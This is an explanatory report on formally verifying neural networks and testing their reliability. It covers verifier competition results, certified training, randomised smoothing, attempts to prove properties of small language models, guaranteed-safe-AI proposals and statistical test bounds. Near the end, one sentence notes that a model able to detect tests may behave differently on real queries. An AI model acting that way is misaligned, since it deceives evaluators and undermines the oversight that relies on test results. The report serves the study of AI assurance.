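Reluplex took days on some ACAS Xu properties, but the benchmark is now easy. Three tools solved all 186 problems within the limit of 116 seconds per problem, and α,β-CROWN took about two seconds on each of the first ten. There were 47 counterexamples, each showing that a property is false for the network tested.

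The results for VGG16 and the vision transformers show that a network's size is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. VGG16 has about 2,000 times as many weights as the transformers, yet α,β-CROWN settled all of its problems. Some of the VGG16 properties allow only one pixel to change, which probably leaves most nodes stable, while others allow all 150,528 colour values to change. Vision transformers use the same type of architecture as language models, which multiplies pairs of values that both depend on the input. Straight lines approximate these products less well than they approximate a ReLU. The transformers in the competition had only two or three layers and classified about 60% of ordinary test images correctly.

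These percentages do not estimate how many real verification problems the tools could settle. The participants voted on which problems would count, and the people who proposed the transformer problems had removed those that a simple method could prove easily and those for which an attack program found a counterexample.

### How small the permitted changes are

Most of the image problems concern local robustness, so X contains all images within a stated distance of one given image. For the vision transformers, no colour value may change by more than 1/255, which is one step on the usual 0–255 brightness scale and too small for people to notice. In the indoor recognition problems, the limits on camera movement are as small as a hundredth of a millimetre for a shift and a 4,000th of a degree for a turn.

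The verifier checks ranges of pixel values rather than the camera's positions directly. The people who proposed the problems calculated the lowest and highest value of each pixel during the movement, and X contains every combination of values within those ranges. A proof therefore covers more images than the movement can produce, and a counterexample may be an image that no camera position would give.

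The traffic-sign networks classified between 82% and 96% of German test signs correctly. In each verification problem, every colour value may change by up to 1, 3, 5, 10 or 15 units. α,β-CROWN found adversarial examples for 36 of the 45 problems, and no tool proved any of the other nine.

### Training a network so that it can be verified

Developers can make proofs easier by changing how they train the network. Ordinary training adjusts the weights to reduce the errors on individual examples. Certified training also computes bounds on the outputs over a small region around each example, and adjusts the weights so that even the worst value within the bounds gives the right answer. This tends to produce networks with tight bounds, but usually makes them less accurate.

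Researchers measure this trade-off with two kinds of accuracy. Standard accuracy is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly. Certified accuracy is the share that it classifies correctly and for which a verifier has proved that no permitted change to the image alters the classification. Ladner and colleagues report both for six networks trained to be certifiably robust. The verifier, α,β-CROWN, ran for up to 1,000 seconds on each of 10,000 test images per network.

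| Images and permitted change | Network | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Normal width | 83.54% | 66.04% | 658 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 1,433 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Normal width | 57.19% | 35.49% | 134 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 132 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Normal width | 41.21% | 27.81% | 236 |
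| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 401 |

CIFAR-10 is a set of small photographs in ten classes, and ordinary networks classify well over 90% of them correctly. With a permitted change of 2/255, the normal-width network has a standard accuracy of 83.54% and a certified accuracy of 66.04%. With a permitted change of 8/255, the corresponding network has a certified accuracy of 35.49%.

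The timeouts make some comparisons uncertain. For CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the wide network may be more robust than the normal-width network, even though its certified accuracy is lower, at 60.28%. α,β-CROWN timed out on 14.33% of images for the wide network and 6.58% for the normal-width one, so the true share of images that are both correctly classified and robust could be as high as 74.6% and 72.6% respectively. Across all six networks, the 2,994 timeouts used about 35 days of computing time.

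### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing gives a statistical guarantee for networks that are too large for these proofs. The developer makes many copies of the input, adds different random noise to each, runs the network on all of them and uses the most common answer. The guarantee applies to this voting procedure, not to the original network.

It relies on the overlap between the noise around one input and the noise around a nearby input. Suppose that the noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and that noisy copies of a photograph get the answer "stop sign" with probability p. If p is well above one half, a small shift of the photograph cannot reduce it to one half. In 2019 Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter proved exactly how large a shift is safe. The most common answer stays the same for every change smaller than

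R = σΦ⁻¹(p),

where Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations below which a bell curve has a share p of its area.

The formula comes from the worst possible case, in which the network answers "stop sign" everywhere on one side of a flat boundary and something else everywhere on the other side. If the boundary is Φ⁻¹(p) standard deviations of the noise away from the photograph, the noisy photograph stays on the "stop sign" side with probability p. An attacker who moves the photograph straight to the boundary reduces that probability to one half. For a boundary of any other shape, the attacker has to move the photograph at least as far to do the same.

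If σ is 0.25 on a scale where colour values run from 0 to 1, and p is 0.99, then R is 0.58. R limits the length of the whole change, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the colour values. An attacker can therefore change a few pixels a lot, but if all 150,528 values of a photograph shift equally, each can move by only about 0.4 of a brightness step. Cohen and his colleagues reported a certified accuracy of 49% for changes of length up to 0.5 on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs that verifiers could not handle at the time.

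Nobody knows p exactly, so the developer estimates a lower limit from a sample. If 100,000 noisy copies all get the same answer, the developer can be 99.9% confident that p is at least 0.99993, which makes R about 3.8σ. The remaining 0.1% is the chance that sampling luck makes the estimate too high. More noise gives a larger R as long as the network still recognises the images, but heavy noise hides the details it needs. Certifying an image also takes thousands of runs, which is a serious drawback for a system that must react within milliseconds.

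Two competition tools from Vanderbilt University, NNV and n2v, also include a statistical method called conformal prediction. It uses a sample of runs to calculate a range that will contain the next output with a chosen probability. This method also scales to large networks, but it allows a small share of exceptions among inputs drawn in the same way as the sample, and an attacker may look for those exceptions. Randomised smoothing, by contrast, covers every change shorter than R, unless the estimate of p was too high.

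### Wrong answers from verifiers

A verifier is itself a program that may contain mistakes. In the competition, a tool gains 10 points for a correct answer and loses 150 for an incorrect one. The organisers usually don't know the right answer in advance. If two tools disagree, the one that claims a violation has to produce a counterexample, because anyone can check one by running the network. The following tools received penalties in the main track in 2026:

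| Tool | Penalties | Problems settled |
|---|---|---|
| Agate | 955 | 254 |
| NeuralSAT | 94 | 2,637 |
| nnenum | 58 | 1,378 |
| SuperSimple | 14 | 1,551 |
| Act | 10 | 1,558 |
| SobolBox | 2 | 559 |
| CORA | 1 | 1,776 |
| α,β-CROWN | 1 | 3,164 |

Not all of these penalties were for false proofs, because the count includes missing or invalid counterexamples. Agate's developer attributes its invalid counterexamples to a late bug in the code that writes them out. The other five tools, including Vibecheck, had no penalties.

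A tool can receive few penalties and still be unsound. SobolBox samples the network and reports a property as proved if the highest and lowest outputs it finds are acceptable. Its developer describes such results as unsound, since an untested input might give a more extreme output. Yet SobolBox received no penalties on ACAS Xu, where it reported 115 proofs, because a tool is penalised for a false proof only if another tool finds a counterexample.

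α,β-CROWN's team therefore contributed a set of 60 problems called SoundnessBench, some of which have deliberately hidden counterexamples. Its own tool received its only penalty there, and NeuralSAT received eight. The vision transformer problems are much less useful for exposing mistakes, because their authors had filtered out nearly all those with known counterexamples. Act reported proofs for all 200 of them, compared with 123 for α,β-CROWN, but this result alone cannot distinguish a better method from an unsound one. There is a precedent for caution. In 2024, as Brix and colleagues report, the α,β-CROWN team discovered that the competition version of a rival verifier, Marabou, was unsound on vision transformers. Marabou passed part of the work to a commercial optimiser, which could report that no counterexample existed where researchers expected one.

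Some researchers are developing verifiers that, like proof assistants, produce proofs that a small program can check. Ladner and colleagues have a long-term goal of requiring such proofs in the competition. Until then, people who rely on a neural-network proof usually have to trust the whole verifier.

### Rounding errors

Many verifiers treat a network's arithmetic as exact, but computers round numbers. In the common 32-bit format, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 gives 0, because the format cannot store 100,000,001. Doing the subtraction first gives the right answer, 1. Different processors and software libraries add up a node's inputs in different orders, so the same network can produce slightly different outputs on two machines. If two scores are almost tied, this can change the network's advice.

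A proof about the exact network may therefore be false for the network that runs on an aircraft or in a car. Earlier competitions allowed inputs slightly outside the permitted limits, so one tool could receive credit for a "counterexample" to a property that another had correctly proved. In 2026 the inputs had to satisfy the limits exactly. The organisers accepted outputs that missed the unsafe set by up to 0.0001, but did not use such cases to penalise a tool that had proved the property. They also specified the version of the software that runs the network. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the competition repeatable but does not define a valid counterexample that holds on every machine.

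Verifiers can account for rounding by rounding lower limits down and upper limits up. The developers of PyRAT, which came third, say its results are sound despite rounding when it runs on an ordinary processor. Engineers can also require the proof to leave a margin. If rounding cannot change an output by more than 0.001, a proof that the exact output is at most 2.999 guarantees that the computed one is at most 3. Engineers still have to establish the limit on rounding error for the hardware and software in use.

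### Networks that steer something

The ACAS Xu proofs concern open-loop properties, which describe the network's output at a single step. A proof about a whole flight has to cover many steps. Bak and Tran analysed whole flights and found collision courses.

One approach calculates all the states the system can reach. It starts with a set of states, bounds the network's commands, calculates where these can take the system, then repeats this from the resulting states. Small overestimates can grow quickly. Suppose a system's state is a number x, its controller always gives the command −x/2, and the next state is x plus the command, so each step halves x. If x starts between −1 and 1, and the verifier assumes the command could be any number between −1/2 and 1/2 whatever x is, it calculates a range of −1.5 to 1.5 for the next state. After ten steps, the calculated range extends to about 58 on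 either side of zero, but the true range extends to only about 0.001. Verifiers avoid much of this overestimation by recording how the command depends on the state, as linear relaxation does.

Engineers can also look for an invariant, as in proofs about conventional programs. They train a second network, called a certificate, that marks a set of states as safe. The verifier must then prove that every marked state satisfies the safety limits and that the controller always takes the system from one marked state to another. The competition had 12 such problems, for control tasks with two to six state variables. Three tools settled all 12, proving six and finding counterexamples to the other six.

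A related set of 80 problems concerns the stability of a drone that moves in two dimensions. A certificate gives each state of the drone a number, and the verifier tries to prove that this number falls at every step until the drone is near its target. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck each proved 68 of the properties and found counterexamples to the other 12. The equations of the drone's motion include functions such as sines, which are harder to bound than ReLUs, so the problems use a small neural network that imitates the motion. The proofs therefore apply only to the imitation, and extending them to a real drone would require a bound on the difference between the two.

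### Why local robustness is not safety

A network is locally robust if its answer stays the same near a given input, even if that answer is wrong. For example, a collision-avoidance network that always gives "clear of conflict" is perfectly robust. Certified accuracy excludes such cases by counting only correct answers, but it requires a test set with known answers and does not cover inputs far from that set. Athavale and colleagues also argue that local proofs can miss unsafe behaviour in regions nobody has checked.

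Proofs about the regions around test images cover a tiny fraction of all possible images. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values. If each value may change by up to 2/255, the region around one image covers at most about one part in 10^5543 of all possible images, so proofs about 10,000 test images cover at most about one part in 10^5539. This fraction exaggerates the problem, because most of the remaining images are noise that no camera would produce. But a sign photographed from a different angle or in fog is also far outside the region around the original photograph.

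Global robustness is a stronger property than local robustness. In its simplest form, it requires every pair of nearby inputs to get the same answer. Almost no useful network has this property, because gradually changing an input with one answer into an input with another must switch the answer somewhere along the way. Athavale and colleagues therefore require two nearby inputs to get the same answer only if the network is confident about both, which suits systems that pass uncertain cases to a person. Their verifier handled networks with a single layer of 500 ReLU nodes or six layers of 50, whereas the previous best had managed about 15 nodes. The property is much harder to prove than local robustness because the verifier has to compare two runs of the network over the whole input space. A proof still doesn't show that the confident answers are right.

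To prove that a network's answers are right, engineers need a specification that describes the inputs by their meaning. This is possible for ACAS Xu because an engineer can write "the intruder is close and straight ahead" as ranges for distance and angle. Nobody can write similar ranges for all photographs that contain a pedestrian. A partial solution is to attach a second network that generates images from a few meaningful numbers, such as the distance to a car or the slant of a handwritten digit, and to verify both networks together. In the competition, six tools settled all 72 problems about slanted digits, proving 64 and finding counterexamples to eight. Such a proof covers every image that the generator can produce from the permitted numbers, but engineers need separate evidence that real images resemble the generated ones.

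## Can proof reach a large language model?

The winning verifier in the 2026 competition often failed on small vision transformers, and the language model inside the company's agent is far larger. The company would like a proof that the agent never does anything harmful, but the calculation grows too fast for existing verifiers. Faster computers would help with that, but the proof also needs a formula for "harmful", which nobody has written.

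### What attention does to bounds

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. In every layer, components called attention heads pass information between tokens. A head calculates a list of numbers called a query for the token it is processing, and two more lists, a key and a value, for every token so far. It multiplies the query by each key, number by number, and adds up the products to get a score for each token. A function called softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1. The head outputs the weighted average of the values.

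A verifier has to allow for a set of inputs, so the queries, keys and values are uncertain, and the attention head multiplies them together. Suppose one number in the query and one in the key both equal x, which lies between −1 and 1. Their product is x², which lies between 0 and 1, but a verifier that tracks only each number's range calculates −1 to 1.

Softmax causes a similar loss. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with three tokens. The first token's weight is between 0.5 and 0.7, the second's between 0.3 and 0.5, and the third's between 0.2 and 0.4. Going by the ranges alone, the first two tokens could tie at 0.5. But the weights must add up to 1, and the first and third are at least 0.5 and 0.2, so the second is at most 0.3. The first token therefore always has the most weight, but a verifier can prove this only if it keeps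 track of the sum.

These errors multiply because each layer starts from the bounds of the layer before. GPT-2 small, the smallest version of OpenAI's 2019 language model, has 12 layers. If each layer made the bounds three times too wide, the final bounds would be about half a million times too wide and would rule out almost nothing. Developers could train a model to keep its steepness below a limit, but *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues, 2026) argues against this because such a limit stops attention heads from picking out one token sharply, an ability that makes these models powerful.

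### Too many prompts to list

GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so there are about 10^47 prompts of ten tokens. Agarwal and colleagues point out that a verifier that can only run the model and read its outputs may have to try them all, because the model might fail on just one. A practical proof needs a compact description of many prompts, much as ranges of distance and angle describe many encounters for ACAS Xu.

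Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, describe many versions of a sentence as a single set. Each word is represented by a list of numbers, which can be treated as a point in space. For each word in the sentence, the set includes the points for all its synonyms and the points between them. If each of 20 words has five options, the set covers all 5^20 versions of the sentence, about 95 trillion. It also contains points that correspond to no word, so a verifier may find a violation that no real sentence would cause.

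Another approach is to fix the prompt and examine what the model might write next. *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* (Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb, 2025) presents LLMChecker, a tool that does this by following only the most likely tokens at each step, up to a set length. For Google's Gemma model, the three most likely tokens have a combined probability of about 90% on average. Following three tokens at each of ten steps gives 59,049 continuations, few enough to list. But if each step keeps 90% of the probability, ten steps keep only 0.9^10, or about 35%. Even if none of the listed continuations is biased, the model may still write something biased in the other 65% of cases.

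Agarwal and colleagues propose translating the model into a weighted automaton, a simpler machine with a fixed number of states, for which verification methods already exist. Their translation covers a one-layer transformer. It starts from a table with a row for every text up to a chosen length. With GPT-2's vocabulary, a limit of two tokens means about 2.5 billion rows.

### What researchers proved in 2026

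Researchers have nevertheless proved some narrow properties of small language models, mostly GPT-2. Ladner and Althoff studied the simpler networks that interpretability researchers train to imitate one part of a language model. The active nodes of these networks, called features, are easier to label in words than those of the original, so a safety auditor might use them to recognise a request about growing a pathogen. In one example, replacing words with synonyms changed the main features from the laboratory sense of "culture" to the workplace sense, so the auditor would have let the request through.

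A verifier bounded how far the imitation could differ from the original, one layer at a time. In an early layer of GPT-2, the bound was typically below 1, but synonyms can change the numbers in GPT-2 itself by about as much. The bounds were worse in later layers. Training one imitation with the verifier's bounds cut its certified difference from the original by about 90%. Even then, the verifier could prove that a feature would survive a change of synonyms for only two or three of the 20 strongest features. Some of this fragility comes from GPT-2 itself, since replacing a single word with a synonym changed its prediction of the next token in 21% of cases.

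These certificates concern the accuracy of an explanation and do not limit what GPT-2 writes. They do not yet combine into a proof about the whole model, because the input set assumed for each layer comes from samples. That would require proving that everything one layer can produce falls inside the set assumed for the next. At one middle layer, the assumed set is about five times too small. Ladner and Althoff write that the verifiers "do not scale yet to the full model".

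Zhang and colleagues certify which token an attention head gives the most weight. Earlier researchers had identified two heads in GPT-2's first layer as detectors of repeated names. When the team let every input number change by up to 0.0005, they could prove that one head kept the same top token in all 60 test sentences, but could prove this for the other head in only one of them. Inspecting single inputs would not have revealed this difference in robustness.

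The first-layer results are full proofs. For deeper layers, the team usually estimates part of the error by sampling and multiplies the estimate by a safety factor of 1.5 or 2. The team reports what it believes is the first end-to-end verification of a model with 124 million weights, and found no counterexample in 450 checks, but because the error bound relies on sampling, this result is evidence, not proof. The permitted changes are also tiny. In the main tests, these changes were 3–7% of the distance to the nearest different token, so the certificate for a prompt did not cover any other prompt, even one with a single word changed.

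Somani (2026), in *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, verified a small but recognisable behaviour, closing a quotation with the same kind of mark, single or double, that opened it. Somani first had to make a GPT-2-sized model easy to verify by replacing softmax with a piecewise-linear function, removing a normalisation step from every layer, and replacing some attention heads with short programs. A verifier then took 67 seconds to prove that the final circuit, which has three connections, chooses the right mark on all 1,280 prompts in a fixed list.

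Anyone could have checked those 1,280 answers by running the circuit. The proof adds that small disturbances to the model's final internal numbers can't change the choice. Suppose the right mark's score leads the wrong one's by m, and the two scores multiply the internal numbers by weights u₁, u₂, … and v₁, v₂, …. If each internal number changes by at most ε, the choice stays the same as long as

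m > ε(|u₁ − v₁| + |u₂ − v₂| + …).

This held on every prompt for ε = 0.01.

The result applies only to the altered model and the listed prompts, and Somani reports a counterexample outside the list. On a nearly identical task, choosing between square and curly closing brackets, the circuit gave exact answers only when it included all 144 attention heads. Somani also installed a program in a much smaller model and then retrained it. The model recovered the right behaviour but bypassed the program. Somani concludes that, at this scale, "we must build the object we can verify", but nobody has built a useful language model that way.

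### Proofs that use an explanation of the model

Ordinary verification doesn't require understanding what a network has learned. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, investigated whether such understanding would make proofs about a network shorter. They trained 151 tiny transformers, each with one layer and one attention head, to pick the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. By examining the weights, they found that the head gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the whole number just below it, then copies what it attends to. The largest number therefore dominates the output.

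The proofs set a lower limit on each model's accuracy over all possible inputs. There are 64^4 inputs, or about 17 million, so a computer can run the model on every one. This is a valid proof and gives the exact accuracy, but it is very long. A shorter proof uses the fact that attention produces an average. If a model is right on certain simple lists, with at most three different numbers in each, it must also be right on the lists that combine them, so the computer can skip those. The shortest proofs also replace parts of the calculation with approximations taken from the explanation of how the model works, and assume the worst case for whatever the approximations leave out.

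| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Average accuracy guaranteed |
|---|---|---|
| Run the model on every input | about 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check only the simple lists | about 34 million | 95.31% |
| Approximate parts of the calculation as well | about 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, without one refinement | about 2 million | 34.9% |

Checking only the simple lists makes the proof about four million times shorter and lowers the guaranteed accuracy by less than five percentage points. The refinement in the last two rows deals with parts of the calculation that share an input. Without it, the proof allows the shared input to take different values in different parts. This also made the bounds on the two-node network too wide. *Evaluating Explanations (2025)* recommends the method as a general test of explanations, because a more faithful explanation gives a shorter proof or a tighter bound.

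The main obstacle is everything the explanation leaves out, which looks like random noise to a researcher. Errors with random signs mostly cancel, but a proof without information about the signs must allow for the case where they all add up. When Gross and colleagues approximated several tables of weights separately, the worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the real one, which made the guarantee useless. They suspect that many networks have no short explanation of why such errors cancel. If so, the problem will be much worse in a model with dozens of layers than in their one-layer models. They suggest accepting estimates of the typical case instead, but these would guarantee nothing about the worst case.

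### Is verification impossible in principle?

All these difficulties arise from limited computing power. Hasan (2026) argues in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* that a more fundamental limit applies however much computing power is available. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string of symbols is the length of the shortest program that prints it. A short program can print a million zeros, but printing the results of a million coin tosses almost certainly takes a program about as long as the list itself.

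Hasan writes each interaction with an AI system as a string x, which contains the input, the output and the policy that the output must obey. P(x) means that the output obeys the policy, and K(x) is the complexity of x. The theorem says that, for any sound proof system that can express such statements, once n is large enough the system can't prove any statement of the form

P(x) and K(x) > n.

Suppose a system could prove, for some particular x, that every program that prints x is longer than n bits, where n = 1 billion. Someone could then write a program that goes through all possible proofs in order, stops at the first one that proves a statement of this form for that n, and prints the x in that statement. The program might need 100,000 bits for its fixed part and 30 more for the number n. It would then print x with only 100,030 bits, contradicting the statement. A sound system never proves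 anything false, so the proof cannot exist.

The theorem is correct, but its proof does not depend on the policy. The contradiction comes entirely from the claim that x is complex, K(x) > n, so it would still arise if P(x) meant "x equals x". Gregory Chaitin published this limit on proving complexity in 1974. The theorem does not support Hasan's further conclusion that no fixed verifier can certify every compliant interaction above a given complexity, because a verifier only has to prove P(x), not that x is complex. For example, if the policy is that a car's commanded speed must not exceed 30 miles per hour, a verifier can certify every compliant interaction by checking the commanded speed, however complex the camera images in the input are.

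Hasan recommends attaching a separate proof of compliance to each output. This is sensible where such proofs exist, but if complex interactions really could not be certified, they would have no proof to attach. Rice's theorem does limit what can be proved about some properties, such as what an arbitrary script will do. Neither Hasan's result nor Rice's theorem prevents engineers from proving something about one particular system, as the seL4 team did.

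### Nobody has a formula for "harmful"

Even a perfect verifier would need a specification. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) considers the requirement that a chatbot never give harmful advice. Whether advice does harm depends on facts outside the conversation. Advice to take aspirin may help one person but endanger another who has a bleeding disorder. The requirement could instead be that the model never gives advice it "believes" to be harmful, but verifying this would require a reliable way to extract beliefs from its weights. People also disagree about whether some outcomes count as harm.

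Researchers usually specify something simpler than harm that a program can measure. LLMChecker can test for bias by counting the male and female terms in a text, but a text with equal numbers of each may still claim that women make bad engineers. Somani's specification covers only the choice between two quotation marks. Such specifications can be exact because they describe the text, whereas harm depends on what happens after somebody reads it or a computer acts on it.

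### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues propose to include those consequences in the proof. Their group includes the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, as well as Clark Barrett, who helped to create Reluplex. What they call guaranteed safe AI has three parts:

- A world model describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect its surroundings.
- A safety specification states which of those effects are acceptable.
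- A verifier proves that the system meets the specification if the world model is right, or gives an upper limit on the probability that it does not.

For a system that designs medicines, the specification might limit how toxic a molecule may be, and the world model would predict toxicity from the molecule's structure. The verifier could then check each proposed molecule before anyone makes it. It would not have to analyse the network that proposed the molecule, so it would not matter how large or opaque that network was. This resembles runtime assurance, but uses a model of consequences instead of a simple rule about heights or speeds.

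The proposal ranks world models on a scale. A trained simulator that nobody can inspect is near the bottom. Models that human experts have fully checked are higher, and models proved consistent with the laws of physics are higher still. Engineers already write adequate models by hand for some aircraft controllers, but Dalrymple and colleagues accept that this may be impossible for systems that deal with people or the economy. For those systems, another AI system would have to produce most of the model.

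Critics doubt that anyone can model enough of the world. Andrew Dickson's 2024 essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* argues that proofs about the physical world can at best cover rough approximations of it, and that the most worrying threats are too complex to model. Dalrymple and colleagues had anticipated this objection and reply that a world model can include its own uncertainty. If the model is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each step, a guarantee over n steps still holds with a probability of at least (1 − ε)^n. But with ε = 0.001, the bound falls to 37% after 1,000 steps, and an agent may take that many in one long task.

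They suggest that the world model can allow for a range of human actions instead of predicting which ones people will take. The verifier must then show that the system is safe for all of them. The seL4 proof treats users' programs this way, which works because a kernel can refuse forbidden requests. A chatbot can't control what its readers do, so if the world model allows them to do anything, almost any useful answer could lead to harm.

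They also argue that an AI system that could carry out dangerous plans would have to predict the world well, so sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. This is a reason to think accurate prediction is possible, but it does not show that people could inspect or trust the model making the predictions. They acknowledge that a model of human behaviour may be either accurate or understandable, but not both. Their strongest reply is that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and with a world model they are at least written down. Reviewers can then challenge the written assumptions, but not any that nobody thought to include.

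In 2024 the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funding body, backed the approach with a £59 million programme called Safeguarded AI, which Dalrymple designed. It aimed to build a "gatekeeper" that checks a capable AI system's work in a limited field, such as balancing an electricity grid. A limited field makes the specification much easier to write, because engineers already know which voltages and loads a grid must stay within.

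The *Singapore Consensus* (2025), a list of research priorities in AI safety, says that researchers cannot yet use quantitative and formal verification "to make strong assurance about frontier system behaviours". It came from a conference of more than 100 researchers and officials, including supporters of this approach. Bengio and Russell helped to plan the conference, and Dalrymple contributed. The proofs of 2026 do not change this judgement about verification, since they concern very narrow properties of models far smaller than those at the frontier. The *Singapore Consensus* also describes work on proving that code written by AI systems, and the measures that contain those systems, meet precise specifications. For the company's agent, that would mean verifying the program that checks its requests, but not the language model itself.

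## How much does a long run of tests without failure prove?

Nobody can yet prove that the language model inside the company's agent behaves safely, so the company has to run the agent and count its failures. Suppose the agent completes all 10,000 test tasks correctly. Its true failure rate may still be above zero, but a short calculation gives an upper limit on that rate.

### The rule of three

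Let p be the probability that a system fails a test, and suppose the tests are independent. The system passes one test with probability 1 − p, and n tests in a row with probability (1 − p)^n. If p is large, a long run of passes would be a remarkable coincidence. By convention, statisticians reject any value of p that would make the run less likely than one in 20. The largest value they keep satisfies

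(1 − p)^n = 0.05.

When p is small, (1 − p)^n is very close to e^(−np). Then np is the natural logarithm of 20, which is almost exactly 3, so

p ≈ 3/n.

The rule of three gives a 95% upper bound of about 3/n on the failure probability after n tests without failure. The 95% describes the method, not a particular system. Of all systems with a failure probability above 3/n, fewer than one in 20 would pass all n tests. *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) gives the 99% bound as 4.6/n. To claim at most one failure in 1,000 demands, a team needs 3,000 tests without failure for 95% confidence or 4,600 for 99%. One failure in the n tests raises the 95% bound from 3/n to about 4.7/n.

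For the agent's 10,000 tasks, the bound is 0.0003. Suppose a language model also passes 10,000 tests without a failure, and its developer then puts it into a service that answers a billion queries a day. The test results are compatible with up to 300,000 failures a day. The actual number may be much lower or even zero, because 3/n is an upper limit, not an estimate. The developer would need three billion passes without a failure to bring the limit down to one failure a day.

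The same rule works for hours of operation. Some aircraft systems must fail catastrophically no more than once in a billion hours on average, and demonstrating that with 95% confidence takes three billion hours without failure, or about 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, consider this requirement reasonable. In a fleet of 1,000 aircraft, a system that only just meets the requirement still has about a one in ten chance of failing at least once in 30 years, and each aircraft has many such systems.

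### Testing many copies, or testing faster

A team can save time by testing several copies at once. Butler and Finelli calculate how much time this saves for a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Such a system runs for an average of 10 billion hours before it fails.

| Copies under test | Average wait for the first failure |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1,141,550 years |
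| 10 | 114,155 years |
| 100 | 11,415 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years |

Fault-tolerant flight computers are so expensive that testers can rarely afford more than ten. Stopping at the first failure gives the shortest possible test of this kind, but leaves a large risk of accepting a bad system or rejecting a good one.

Butler and Finelli allow one exception, for systems that make few decisions and that engineers can test much faster than real time. A flight controller that reads its inputs ten times a second makes 360,000 decisions in ten hours. If each test takes a tenth of a second, the average wait for a failure is 1.14 million years. A system that decides once an hour makes only ten decisions in that time, so the wait falls to about 32 years. The wait is 16 months at one decision a day and 16 days at one a month.

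They expected little from this exception. Nobody can slow down a flight controller's inputs, slower systems usually need more computing for each decision, and someone has to check every answer. Cheap computing has since made the exception more useful. The 32-year test would take a little over a day on 10,000 computers. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), which looks back at their earlier paper, Littlewood and Strigini agree that engineers can now simulate very extensive testing. The main doubt is then whether the test equipment and the oracle can be trusted.

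A company whose language model answers a billion queries a day can run a great many tests, but it also needs to know which answers were wrong. A person who spent one minute checking each of three billion answers would need about 5,700 years without a break. An automatic judge is faster, but it also makes mistakes.

### Why finding and fixing faults does not shorten the wait

Developers normally repair the faults they find, so a program's past failures are some evidence of its progress. Reliability-growth models fit a curve to the failure rates after successive repairs and extend it to predict the present rate.

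Butler and Finelli applied such a model to six programs from an earlier experiment. One program failed on 98% of inputs after its developers removed the first bug, 11% after the second and 0.08% after the sixth. On the fitted curve, each repair divided the failure rate by about four, so the program would need 23 repairs to reach the rate required for the ten-hour flight. Finding the 23rd bug would take about 340,000 years of running, because it would so rarely cause a failure. For the other five programs, finding the last bug would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years. All these figures depend on the generous assumption that the curve continues unchanged far beyond the data.

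Real projects show the same diminishing returns. In a command-and-control system that Littlewood and Strigini analysed, the average time between failures rose from 289 seconds after the 40th failure to 1,054 seconds after the 130th. The testers had to run the program almost 12 times as long to get this less than fourfold improvement.

In 1984, E. N. Adams published a study of problem reports at IBM that sorted faults by how often each would appear. *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* reproduces his figures for nine products. In every product, about a third of the faults were in the rarest class, where each would appear about once in 5,000 years. Another 27–29% would each appear about once in 1,600 years. The most frequent class, where each fault would appear about every 19 months, never contained more than about 1% of the faults.

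Suppose a program has 1,000 faults of the rarest kind, each causing a failure about once every 5,000 years. Together they make the program fail about once every five years, and removing one lowers the failure rate by only 0.1%. A tester with one machine will probably never see most of these faults. A supplier with 5,000 customers will see each of them about once a year, so faults that testing missed turn up after release.

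A repair can also introduce a new fault, and the earlier test results don't limit how serious it might be. For safety-critical software, *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* therefore recommends treating a repaired program as a new one and counting only the successes since the last repair. A team that needs 4,600 passes in a row and finds a fault on test 4,000 would have to restart its count after the repair.

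### What the calculation assumes

The bound of 3/n holds only if the tests follow the operational profile and are independent of each other, the oracle detects every failure, and the system tested is the one people will use.

Ladkin and Littlewood insist that the inputs in testing and in later use must have identical distributions, not just similar ones. They describe critical software with a hidden maintenance mode, in which it stops doing its normal job. A particular combination of inputs switches this mode on. Ordinary users never send that combination, so it doesn't appear in the supplier's records. A new customer whose equipment occasionally produces it will see failures despite years of perfect records.

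Conditions outside a program's official inputs can also affect whether it works. In another of their examples, a developer assured assessors that a program did not depend on satellite navigation signals. When the assessors jammed these signals, the program soon stopped working properly.

A small mismatch between tests and real use can greatly weaken the bound. If a share d of real inputs is of a kind the tests left out, the system might fail on all of them, so the bound rises from 3/n to about 3/n + d. Suppose one query in 1,000 comes from people who use a chatbot for something its developer never tested. After 10,000 successful tests, the bound is then 0.0013 instead of 0.0003, and more tests of the same kind cannot bring it below 0.001. The same problem arises with a model that can detect tests, since it may behave differently on real queries.

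Tests are not independent if they are too alike. A team might write 100 questions and have a program reword each one 100 times. If the model treats all the rewordings of a question the same way, the team has run 100 independent tests, not 10,000, and the bound is 3%.

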